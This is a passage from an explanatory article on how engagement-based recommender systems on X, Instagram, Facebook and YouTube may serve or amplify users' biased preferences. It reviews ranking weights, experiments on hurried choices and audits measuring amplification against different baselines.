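# Recommendation systems and users' biased preferences: amplification, diversification and responsibility

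## How a recommender learns a taste for biased content

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. Recommenders assemble the feeds of TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) and pick the films on a streaming service's front page. Most learn from engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as watching, clicking, liking, replying and sharing. A user who lingers on sexist or racist material will therefore usually get more of it. People disagree about whether the platform has then satisfied an existing preference or strengthened a prejudice, whether it should show that user something else, and who is responsible for the result.

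Daniel, an invented user, is nineteen and follows some football accounts on a short-video app. He has never searched for anything about women, but when the app shows him a clip mocking them, he tends to watch it to the end and sometimes replies. Such clips are biased content, meaning content that demeans or stereotypes people because of their sex, race, religion or a similar characteristic.

### From a pool of clips to a ranked feed

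Each time Daniel opens the app, the recommender follows much the same steps. Outsiders know most about how these steps work on X, which has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release from the finished timeline back to its sources. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. Machine-learning models predict how the user will engage with each one. Filters before and after this stage remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag. A last stage mixes the ranked posts with advertisements. Daniel's reactions to the top-ranked posts then become data for the next round of training.

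The models do not predict anything as general as "relevance". JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty separate predictions for every post: that the user will like it, reply, copy the link, follow the author, block the author, and so on, down to how many seconds the user will spend looking. To get one ranking out of sixty numbers, the system multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products:

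*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here each *p* is the predicted probability of one action and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that action. Instagram uses the same form, according to *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at its parent company, Meta.

An example with three actions shows the effect the sum can have. In this example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a full watch 2. These weights and the predictions for Daniel are illustrative.

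| Clip | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Full watch (weight 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football highlights | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Rant against women | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.05 |

The football clip scores 0.10 from likes, 0.10 from replies and 1.00 from watching. The rant scores 0.05, 0.80 and 1.20, so it ranks first even though Daniel is half as likely to like it. Most of its lead comes from replies, and this scoring counts a reply the same whether Daniel is praising the speaker or criticizing him.

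Different weights would give a different feed. If the platform counted likes alone, the football clip would win by two to one. If it left the other two weights where they are, it would have to push the like weight above 18 before football came out ahead. Dropping replies altogether would not be enough, since the rant would still lead by 1.25 to 1.10 on watching. Daniel's habits are identical in all of these cases. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, put the general point well: predicting a reaction is forecasting, while setting what the reaction is worth is a judgement by the platform. (They rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm to study posts linking to unreliable sources, so their results are about misinformation and not about sexism.)

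Platforms revise that judgement often. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, Li and Gao note, X published a reply weight of 5. By early December a like had a weight of 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, JOPR points out, and a rare action needs a large weight to have any noticeable effect. A tenfold weight therefore doesn't mean that a company values a reply ten times as much as a like. On Instagram, engineers tune the weights through live experiments against a few headline measures, so the judgement there lies mostly in choosing what to measure.

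Users can push back to some extent by tapping "not interested". Suppose that a tap has a weight of −50, and that the model gives Daniel a 2% chance of tapping it on the rant and no chance on the football. The rant then loses a full point, drops to 1.05 and falls behind the football. X's actual penalty is steeper, at −55.72 according to Mick, which is 78.7 times the weight of a like, compared with 50 times in this example. But Daniel only watches and doesn't tap anything. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter appeared to leave lingering out of its formula, and approved because ranking by it would favour trashy posts that "people can't help rubbernecking". X has since added lingering, at 0.004 for each predicted second by JOPR's reading, a small amount that viewers add to without deciding to do anything.

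After computing the weighted sum, X also multiplies the scores of most posts from strangers by 0.75 and marks down repeated posts by the same author. If the rant came from a stranger and the football post from an account Daniel follows, the discount would lower the rant's score to about 1.54, which would still rank it first. A label could have a larger effect. Mick reports that once X has labelled a post as an insult aimed at people, the post never reaches the main feed of anyone who doesn't follow its author. It is hard for outsiders to tell how well such labels catch contempt for women. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in the 2025 code that relied on a model, list or setting X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and X's use of its own language model, Grok, to annotate and rank posts had made them harder to inspect.

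### What other users' behaviour adds

Only part of the evidence about Daniel comes from his own history, and some of that history has little to do with content. Chen and colleagues found that on Instagram, the prediction that a viewer will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer likes things in general. Much of the rest of the evidence comes from other people through collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's response from the behaviour of users with similar histories.

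*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives the example of Peter, who likes three films. The system looks for people who liked the same three, finds that all of them also liked *Forrest Gump*, and puts that film at the top of Peter's list. The same method can be applied to clips on Daniel's app. A newcomer there has finished five gym videos and nothing else. Of the ten users with the closest histories, seven, including Daniel, watched a particular rant to the end. The rant becomes a strong candidate to recommend to the newcomer, who has shown no interest in its subject. If Daniel had scrolled past it, the count would have been six. Daniel's viewing on one idle evening on the bus therefore affects, if only slightly, what strangers see as well as what Daniel sees.

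Later systems do this with geometry. In matrix factorisation, the method that came to dominate in the late 2000s, the system gives each user *u* a list of numbers *p*ᵤ and each item *i* a list *q*ᵢ of the same length, typically between 20 and 100 numbers. The predicted score is the inner product of the two:

*s*(*u*, *i*) = *p*ᵤ · *q*ᵢ

The recommender multiplies the first number in the user's list by the first in the item's, does the same for each later pair, and adds the results. Users and items whose lists point the same way match. Training finds whatever values best fit past behaviour, so no engineer decides beforehand what the numbers stand for. One of them might come to track a readiness to watch women being humiliated, without anyone at the company having thought of such a category. The two-tower networks now standard for finding candidates compare users and items in the same way,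 and may also take in facts about the user, such as age or type of phone.

All of this learning relies on reactions to items the system has already shown, a limitation that *Algorithms are not neutral* (Stinson, 2021) describes in detail. As the system narrows its recommendations to fit a user's apparent taste, it collects less of the data that could reveal a wider one. Daniel might have loved cookery clips, but the system never showed him any, so the log contains no evidence of it. Whether this feedback loop also changes Daniel's taste, and not just the system's estimate of it, is a separate question.

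Not every item in a feed is personalised to the user. *AutoLike* (2025) summarises an analysis of TikTok data that found personalised content 30% to 50% of the time, with likes and follows producing the most of it.

### Three things called bias

Suppose someone says that Daniel's feed is biased. They may mean that the clips themselves are biased. A clip in which a man says that women are too stupid to be trusted with money is biased no matter who watches it.

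The bias could also lie in Daniel's choices. He might skip football analysis whenever the pundit is a woman and watch it whenever the pundit is a man. This pattern, called biased choice, disfavours women even if none of the clips demeans anybody. A recommender will learn it as readily as any other pattern and stop offering him women pundits. Stinson cites similar cases in hiring, credit and policing, where systems reproduce past discrimination because their makers trained them on records of past decisions, which need not contain any insults.

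The complaint could also be about stereotyped recommendation, in which the app treats Daniel himself as a stereotype. Before he has watched anything, it offers him fight videos and dating advice from men who despise women, because other young men watched them. Stinson's example is a viewer who watches one episode of *RuPaul's Drag Race* and then gets every coming-of-age story about a gay teenager. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warns in *Influencers, ideology and impact* (updated in August 2026) that platforms may disproportionately show girls content about looks and may steer boys toward aggressive, "hyper-masculine" material. This is advice for parents and gives no figures for either claim.

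People often treat these complaints as interchangeable, but evidence for one doesn't establish another. An audit that counts misogynist clips in the feeds of test accounts measures biased content, but it cannot show that people who watch such clips pass over women when they choose whom to hear or hire. If a platform deleted all the clips, Daniel would still skip the women pundits. Filling a girl's feed with make-up tutorials may be stereotyped recommendation, but it doesn't show what her own attitudes to women are or whether any of the tutorials is demeaning.

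Engineers also use "bias" in a purely statistical sense. In their "debiasing" work on Instagram, Chen and colleagues separated a post's own appeal from factors such as the viewer's habits and the post's general popularity. A feed debiased in this sense could still consist entirely of rants.

### Serving a preference or strengthening a prejudice

One side in the dispute holds that a recommender gives people what they choose. The system correctly predicted that Daniel would watch the rant, but nobody made him watch it. *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, from AI as Normal Technology, grants that predicting engagement also helps people find things they are glad to have found, while recording the complaint that it stokes division. On this view, any prejudice in the feed comes from the users. In a 2019 tweet that Stinson quotes and disputes, the AI researcher Yann LeCun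 made the more general claim that people and data are biased but "learning algorithms themselves are not biased". Those who hold this view would also say that a platform that hid what Daniel keeps watching would be replacing his taste with its own. Platforms describe their own aims in similar terms. Pensler's German news report *Auf GitHub* relates that when X released its code in August 2026, its product chief, Keith Coleman, spoke of wanting a system that people like, trust and find fair.

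The other side argues that the recommender strengthens prejudice and that the platform profits from it. eSafety describes an "influence loop" in which the system uses pauses and watch time to infer what holds a user's attention, then shows similar material more often. Repeated exposure gradually shapes the user's attitudes, which changes the signals the user sends. The regulator lists misogyny and racism among the beliefs that can grow this way. Stinson adds that people may be wrong to blame narrow feeds on closed-minded users, because the algorithm may be keeping them in those feeds. Recommenders make money by raising engagement, and Edelson observes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that the safest design is sometimes not the most profitable.

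The first position is stronger on the forecasts than on the weights. Daniel did watch the rant, but he did not decide that a reply should count ten times as much as a like, and on likes alone he would have had the football. Its defenders can answer that platforms tune the weights to bring people back, and that coming back is a choice as well. It is, though a return to the app is not a request for rants. Clicks and wishes can part company in any case: *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's ranking picked for them. And a feed need not mirror its user, given that an audit of X, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), found the algorithm raising toxic posts by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts with no significant effect for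 right-leaning ones. (Toxic posts are a broader class than sexist or racist ones.)

The second position is that the platform profits from Daniel's contempt for women and also deepens it. Either claim could be true without the other. The platform might earn money from contempt he already had without changing it, or it might deepen his contempt and lose money because enough women gave up on the app. The ranking formula explains how Daniel's lingering leads to more rants in his feed. To find out whether the rants then make him think worse of women, someone would have to measure what he thought before and after seeing them.

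## Whether engagement shows what users want

People who say that a recommender gives users what they choose are assuming that users want what they click on. Economists have often assumed the same, for decent reasons. What people say they want can fail to predict what they do, and their answers can depend on how they are asked. But the assumption may be false for a user like Daniel, who watches in idle moments and has never considered whether he wants clips mocking women.

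### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

A revealed preference is one inferred from a user's behaviour. If Daniel finishes nine out of ten rants, his revealed preference is for rants. A stated preference is what a user says they want when asked, and Daniel might say he would rather see fewer rants. A reflective preference is what the user would want after careful thought. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers use surveys or unhurried choices as stand-ins. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) call people's slow, considered decisions their "preferences", and concede that there is no way to know anyone's true preferences for certain.

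A survey answer may not be carefully considered, since Daniel could tick a box as thoughtlessly as he swipes. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, want software to help people think through their choices. They find simpler policies inadequate because leaving people to their revealed preferences does little about their mistakes, and nudging everyone the same way ignores how much people differ.

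Some experimental evidence suggests that people click on things they would rather not have clicked on. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the items that matched their actual wants, and enjoyed them more. But they did not feel better off, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A platform that judges its recommendations by clicks could therefore be losing users while appearing to please them. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) similarly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first.

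Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) attribute differences between what people prefer and what they do to psychological biases in *Human bias in algorithm design*. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) conclude that algorithms should infer the state of mind behind a click instead of only predicting the next click.

### Choosing in a hurry

Prejudice may be one of those biases. Agan and colleagues, whose study is a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, start from a finding in psychology that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones. They study favouritism toward one's own group over an out-group, meaning people whom one sees as belonging to a different social group. In their model, the probability that a user clicks on a post is

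Pr(click) = σ(*u* × (1 − *b* × *g*))

Here *u* is how much the user values the post, and *g* is 1 if the post comes from an out-group member and 0 otherwise. The bias *b* is larger when the user chooses quickly than when they choose slowly. The logistic function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose that Daniel would value two pieces of football analysis equally, one by a man and one by a woman, so that *u* = 1 for both. Let *b* be 0.1 when he takes his time and 0.5 when he is swiping on the bus (both figures are illustrative). He clicks on the man's clip 73% of the time at either speed. He clicks on the woman's 71% of the time when unhurried and 62% on the bus, and a recommender trained on his bus rides will rate her analysis well below the man's. (The formula only makes sense for posts with some appeal. If *u* is negative, the same bias makes a click on the out-group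 post more likely.)

The recommender then adds to the user's bias. A clip that nobody has seen yet has no click rate, so the recommender uses the average for similar clips. A new clip of a woman pundit whom Daniel would have gladly watched gets the low rate of the ones he skipped. Because the system also pools data across users, a viewer with no such bias can get a ranking that reflects other people's bias.

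To test the model, the researchers asked 981 Americans to pick four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a real review under a stranger's name, such as "Amanda A.", that signaled race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the quality of the films could not explain a preference for one group's recommendations. Some participants had five minutes, were told this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty.

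Rushed participants chose films recommended by out-group members 17.8% of the time, and were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. Among unrushed participants, the gap was 1.4 points, though the paper's regression table puts it at 0.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Hurry widened the gap on either figure. The researchers then trained one ranking model on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same held-out users. The rushed model placed own-group recommendations 2.7 slots above out-group ones, and the unrushed model placed them about 1 slot above.

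A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not find the same result in people's choices. Neither gap was distinguishable from zero, although the sample was too small to rule out favouritism of around 2 points. The models trained on those choices still favoured the men's own group.

| | Gap in choices, unrushed | Gap in choices, rushed | Gap in ranking, unrushed | Gap in ranking, rushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
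| Experiment 1 | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | about 1 slot | 2.7 slots |
| Experiment 2 | 0.8 points (not significant) | 0.5 points (not significant) | 1.9 slots | 3.3 slots |

Agan and colleagues take the second row as evidence that a model can bring out a bias too faint to detect in the raw choices, because it averages away much of the noise. That can happen, but a model fitted to a chance difference will also rank by that difference, and averaging will make the result look just as reliable. Averaging also doesn't explain why the rushed choices, which had the smaller gap, produced the more biased ranking. Perhaps hurried men paid less attention to genre and ratings, so the name accounted for more of what the model could predict. If so, hurry biased the ranking through a different mechanism from the one in the formula.

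A third experiment tested how a biased ranking affects the next round of choices. White men chose in a hurry from a list ordered either randomly or by a model trained on the second experiment's rushed data. The model put own-group recommendations about eight slots higher. The gap in choices was 0.8 points and not significant with the random list, but about 4.3 points with the model's list. People read from the top and stop early, so the biased list made their choices more biased. A platform trained on those choices would estimate a stronger preference than the men had shown when the order was random.

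### Two parts of Facebook

The same researchers looked for this pattern on Facebook. Over video calls, 662 American users shared their screens while an assistant noted the order of the first 60 posts in the News Feed and the apparent race of each person who posted. The users rated every post by a person on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see).

The feed favoured posts by people of the user's own race, although users showed almost no such preference when asked to rate how much they wanted each post. Among posts a user rated equally, those by people of the user's own race ranked 1.19 slots higher. A post rose 1.69 slots for each standard deviation by which the user rated it above their own average, so sharing the user's race had the same effect as a rating about 0.7 standard deviations higher. In the ratings, 25.1% of own-race posts and 24.9% of other posts fell in the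 top quarter.

People You May Know, the Facebook feature that suggests new friends, showed no detectable bias toward users' own group. Data from 436 users ruled out an own-group advantage above 0.187 slots. Agan and colleagues attribute the difference to how people use the two features. In a separate survey of 300 people, users said they deliberated more over adding friends than over reacting to posts. An audit of 200 users in India, which examined religion instead of race, found a similar pattern. At equal ratings, posts by Muslims ranked lower for Hindu users, and vice versa, by 1.11 slots on average. Friend suggestions again showed no detectable bias, though the smaller sample could not rule out one of up to 0.84 slots.

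However, the two features differ in more than speed. The News Feed orders posts from people the user mostly knows, while the friend suggestions order people the user might add. The survey questions also differed. For suggested friends, the researchers asked how familiar each person was, not how much the user wanted to add them. This difference does not seem to hide a bias in the order, since own-group and out-group suggestions had almost identical average positions (30.4 and 30.3). But both audits covered only the order of the first 60 items, so they could miss a group's absence from the list. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of haste. Their audits are good evidence that the News Feed favoured own-group posts beyond what users' ratings would justify, but much weaker evidence that hurried clicking was the reason.

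They are also evidence about bias in what people choose, rather than bias in the content itself. An out-group friend's holiday photos ranked about one place lower than they should have, though nothing in them demeaned anyone. The result is therefore more relevant to the women pundits Daniel skips than to the rants he watches.

### People who hide their prejudice from surveyors

All of this relies on users having told the truth. People may instead give the answer that makes them look better, which researchers call social desirability bias. Someone who would rather not see a Black friend's posts might still rate them a 6 in front of an interviewer. In that case, the News Feed would have learned the real preference, which the survey missed.

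Agan and colleagues reply that they did not tell participants the study concerned race, and that when they asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, nobody mentioned race or bias. They add that hiding a prejudice would mean keeping a running tally across 60 posts. That seems too strong, because a person can be slightly generous to each out-group friend without counting. They also argue that dishonest ratings would have distorted the results for friend suggestions, where they found no bias. But people have little reason to lie about how familiar a face is, so the friend suggestions are a poor check on whether the other ratings were honest. The film experiments avoid this problem because nobody had to declare a preference, but they produced one positive result and one null result on people's choices.

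The objection is stronger for a survey about clips like Daniel's, because telling a stranger that he wants more videos mocking women reveals more about a man than rating a friend's photos does. Surveys about openly biased content will therefore probably understate the demand for it. But if Daniel says "no" because he is ashamed of enjoying the rants, his answer may still reflect quite accurately what he would endorse, even though it misreports what he enjoys.

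Platforms could use even a small survey to correct their rankings. Agan and colleagues suggest asking some users how much they want each item, learning which kinds of content people click on more or less than those answers would predict, and adjusting everyone's ranking accordingly. The platform would not have to name the relevant groups in advance. If it doubts the survey, it could compare a more automatic behaviour, such as hovering over a post, with a more deliberate one, such as sharing an article after reading it, and treat the difference as a sign of bias.

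### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

The Facebook ratings had shown almost no favouritism toward the user's own race or religion. On Twitter, where the groups were political, users' answers did lean toward their own side. Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, judging them all in random order and without knowing which feed they came from.

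The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), calculated from tweets in the chronological feed. Tweets that the ranking picked were angrier (by 0.47 SD), more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile toward a political out-group (0.24 SD). After reading them, users felt worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). Overall, users wanted the ranking's picks a little more than the chronological tweets (0.06 SD), but for political tweets they wanted the ranking's picks less (0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site, so it was a success by the usual measure of revealed preference.

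These effects are modest and concern partisan hostility, not sexism or racism, but they show that a feed can hold people's attention with political posts they would rather see less of. People also don't always choose carefully which accounts to follow. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026) found that more than 3,000 American Facebook users had built up their lists of news pages passively, and that many changed them substantially once a simple tool prompted them to choose again. A chronological feed may therefore already contain much that its user would not choose today.

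Milli and colleagues then built a feed from what users said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets each user had judged. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranking. However, nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. The new feed may therefore have matched users' own views more closely.

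This runs against the Facebook finding, where ranking by users' stated preferences would have shown them more from the other race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate, something people stand by when they think about it. Contempt for women could follow either pattern, and neither study measured it. The Twitter result is also limited because users could only choose among about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had selected, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to keep. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more from their own side.

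### Replying to what one dislikes

People sometimes reply to posts because they object to them, so objection, like haste, can make behaviour differ from wishes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They had each user rate a standard list of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and dominance, and used a language model to label which values each post expressed. They then correlated each user's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts. A score of 1 would mean that the two rankings were in the same order, and −1 that the order was reversed.

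Posts from accounts people followed scored 0.302, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The values X's algorithm favoured when it picked from those posts scored −0.150. The table gives these figures by party, and the figures for users' own behaviour over the following day.

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
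| What the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| What the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| What the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts fit people's values fairly well, but replies do not. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but X's published code had weighted a predicted reply at up to 27 times a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues propose a loop in which a user argues with a post, the system treats the argument as interest, and the next feed contains more posts to argue with. If Daniel's replies to the rants are objections, he may be caught in the same kind of loop.

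The loop is plausible, but nobody has shown that it causes the mismatch. The analysis of users' own behaviour drew on 961 actions by 149 people, of which 6.8%, or about 65, were replies. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037). Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* summarises the study as finding that users engage more with content they disagree with. That claims more than the table shows, because likes and reposts were both far more common than replies and were in line with people's values. The best support for the loop comes from X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, who named the reply prediction as the largest contributor to ragebait (posts designed to make people angry) in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said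 that X had since boosted that prediction fifteenfold for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

Replies also complicate the advice to trust slower behaviour. Writing one takes more thought than letting a video run, and Agan and colleagues class commenting as relatively deliberate. Yet on X, replies matched people's stated values less closely than quick likes did. A platform that gave deliberate actions more weight, regardless of what people used them for, could put more rants in Daniel's feed.

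People's values can also differ from what they want in a feed. A woman who cares a great deal about equality may want to find sexist posts so that she can answer them, and a feed that showed her those posts would score as misaligned even though it gave her what she wanted. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to measuring what users want, because its participants chose which values their X feeds should favour. The resulting order of posts was unrelated to the order produced by X's engagement ranking.

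### A user who approves of what he watches

Owen, another invented user, has the same history on the app as Daniel. He has finished the same rants and replied to the same ones at the same hours, so a recommender that learns only from engagement will treat the two users alike.

Suppose someone asks them both about it. Daniel says he would rather have the football, and that he mostly watches the other clips because they come up. Owen says the men in the clips are right about women and he would like more of them. He has thought about it and read the counter-arguments. Owen's revealed, stated and reflective preferences all agree, so the engagement data accurately describe what he wants. Some people do seek out such material, for example by subscribing to extremist YouTube channels.

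In the model, Daniel's prejudice lies in *b*, which grows with haste, and Owen's lies in *u*, the value he places on the clip. Agan and colleagues allow for both, noting that slow choices can be prejudiced too. Their correction would move rants down in Daniel's feed, because he watches them more than he wants them, but it would leave Owen's feed unchanged, because he watches them as much as he wants them. Ranking by stated preference would have the same effects. Whether a recommender should serve a preference like Owen's is a moral question that can't be settled by surveying users.

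No study described here counted how many viewers of sexist or racist clips resemble Daniel and how many resemble Owen. The Facebook ratings suggest that many people do not endorse the favouritism in their feeds, at least when it involves friends of another race or religion, but the Twitter answers suggest that many are content to keep seeing attacks on their political opponents. A platform could roughly estimate the numbers among its own users by asking whether they want such clips, though some who do, like Owen, would not admit it.

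## What counts as amplifying biased content

A recommender amplifies a kind of content when it shows more of it than some alternative feed, called the baseline, would. The common criticism that recommenders amplify prejudice therefore depends on a baseline, and the claim that an app amplifies sexism is neither true nor false until someone names one.

Suppose that clips demeaning women fill 20% of Daniel's feed. The app amplifies them tenfold compared with their share of everything on the platform (2%), fourfold compared with their share of posts from accounts he follows (5%), and twofold compared with their share of what he has watched in the past (10%).

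| Baseline | Misogynist clips | Amplification | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the platform | 2% | 20 ÷ 2 = 10 | Whether Daniel sees more of them than a random draw would give him |
| Posts from accounts he follows | 5% | 20 ÷ 5 = 4 | Whether he sees more of them than he signed up for |
| His past viewing | 10% | 20 ÷ 10 = 2 | Whether the feed leans further toward them than his own habits do |

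A tenfold ratio is weak evidence of amplification, because personalisation normally produces ratios like that. An app that has learned that Daniel likes football will also show him far more football than a random draw would. The ratio is stronger evidence for a newcomer who follows nobody and has watched only five gym videos. If a fifth of the newcomer's feed consists of rants, their own choices do not explain it.

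Researchers can observe the second baseline fairly easily, because some platforms offer a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. Milli and colleagues used this baseline in their Twitter study, as did the X audit in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. That audit reported percentage changes, so 0% meant the two feeds were alike, and Daniel's fourfold ratio would be 300%. But platforms can also change this baseline by suggesting whom to follow. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) mentions an audit in which test accounts built their networks with or without Twitter's suggestions. If Daniel accepts a few suggestions and the share of rants in posts from accounts he follows doubles to 10%, the measured amplification falls from four to two, though his algorithmic feed contains as many rants as before.

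Past viewing has a similar flaw. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, measure amplification against a user's own history:

amplification = (share of recommendations with a content warning ÷ share of the user's history with that warning) − 1

For Daniel this gives 1, or 100%. If he keeps watching a feed that is 20% rants, his history will move toward 20% too, and the figure will fall toward zero even though the feed hasn't changed. The formula also fails for a user with no rants in their history, since it would divide by zero. In that case, Kovacs and colleagues add one imaginary rant to the history, which is about 10% of a ten-item history but about 1% of a hundred-item one. Two such users with identical feeds could therefore get ratios of 2 and 20.

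In tests of the measure on film ratings and fan fiction, personalised recommendations carried fewer warnings than users' histories, random lists or lists of popular works. So personalisation doesn't have to raise the share of troubling material. But this is weak evidence about a social feed, because the main warnings concerned subjects such as blood and sex, and the systems were poor at predicting what users would choose.

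People who defend recommenders usually compare the feed with a different baseline, what Daniel would watch if he picked everything himself. If he would pick rants 25% of the time, a feed with 20% rants shows him a fifth fewer than he would have picked. The tenfold figure would still be correct. Nobody can observe this baseline directly, though researchers have tried to approximate it.

View counts are another measure. *Antisemitic content nearly seven times more likely to go viral* (Lempkowicz, 2026) reports on 1,960 videos from Instagram accounts that post clips. Only 92 of them (4.7%) were antisemitic, but these were nearly seven times as likely as the others to be among an account's most-viewed videos. The recommender may have pushed them, or viewers may have sent them to friends, and view counts don't distinguish between the two.

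### Who watched extremist channels on YouTube

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) followed 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. A browser extension logged the YouTube videos participants opened and the recommendations that appeared alongside them. Of these participants, 851 had also answered a 2018 survey measuring hostile sexism (open antagonism toward women) and racial resentment. Their 2020 viewing could not have influenced those answers.

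The researchers used experts' lists to class some channels as "alternative" (roughly, anti-woke) and others as "extremist" (roughly, far right). These channels often target women, racial minorities and Jews, but any given video might not demean anyone. The study therefore measured exposure to biased content only indirectly, through exposure to channels.

Just 6.1% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants, about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. Hostile sexism was a strong predictor. Predicted viewing of extremist channels was 0.08 minutes a week for someone with the lowest hostile sexism score and 51 minutes for someone with the highest, though the uncertainty range for the second estimate is 7 to 353 minutes. Racial resentment predicted viewing on its own, but not after controlling for hostile sexism. Feelings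 toward Jews did not predict viewing.

Few viewers of extremist channels found them by accident. People who subscribed to at least one such channel supplied 85% of the views, and nearly half of the views came from pages outside YouTube, such as other social media sites. Only 3% of participants followed a recommendation from one type of channel to a more extreme type in which they had no subscriptions. For extremist channels alone, the figure was 1%.

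When participants were watching a video from an alternative channel, however, 47.9% of the recommendations beside it led to more videos from such channels. These videos made up only 2.96% of everything participants watched, so by that baseline YouTube amplified alternative channels about sixteenfold for people watching one.

YouTube may still bear some responsibility for the viewing that Chen and colleagues measured. They treat their figures as a lower bound because their browser extension missed phones and most browsers, and few heavy viewers of fringe material join such studies. YouTube had also changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce "borderline" videos. People drawn in by the older system may have subscribed by 2020, in which case Chen and colleagues would have counted them as having sought the channels out. Earlier recommendations could even have raised some participants' hostile sexism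 before the 2018 survey. Small percentages also matter at this scale, since 1% of 100 million users is a million people. YouTube also hosts these channels and lets them earn advertising money, however their viewers arrive.

### Bots that copy real viewers

The extension recorded what people chose, but not what they would have seen if they had left the choice to YouTube. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, 93 of them heavy in far-right channels and 32 centrist. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of each history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos, one bot kept copying the real person, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One of these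 always took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar, and the third took a random video from the homepage.

The researchers then subtracted one result from the other:

user's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the bot watched

The difference was positive under all three rules and grew with the amount of far-right material in the person's history. Bots that followed YouTube's recommendations drifted toward the centre, while the people they had been copying did not. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to copying a centrist viewer. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

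This design separates a viewer's taste from the platform's influence much better than a simple log does, but not completely. The people whom the bots copied had already been using YouTube, so recommendations had helped shape the viewing histories used to represent their preferences. If a sidebar has thirty videos and six are far right, a bot choosing at random picks one of the six a fifth of the time, while a real viewer might always pick one. By the researchers' measure, the recommender then has a moderating effect, even though the viewer might never have found those six videos without the sidebar. The researchers also scored channels for partisanship, not sexism or racism.

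### The amplification paradox

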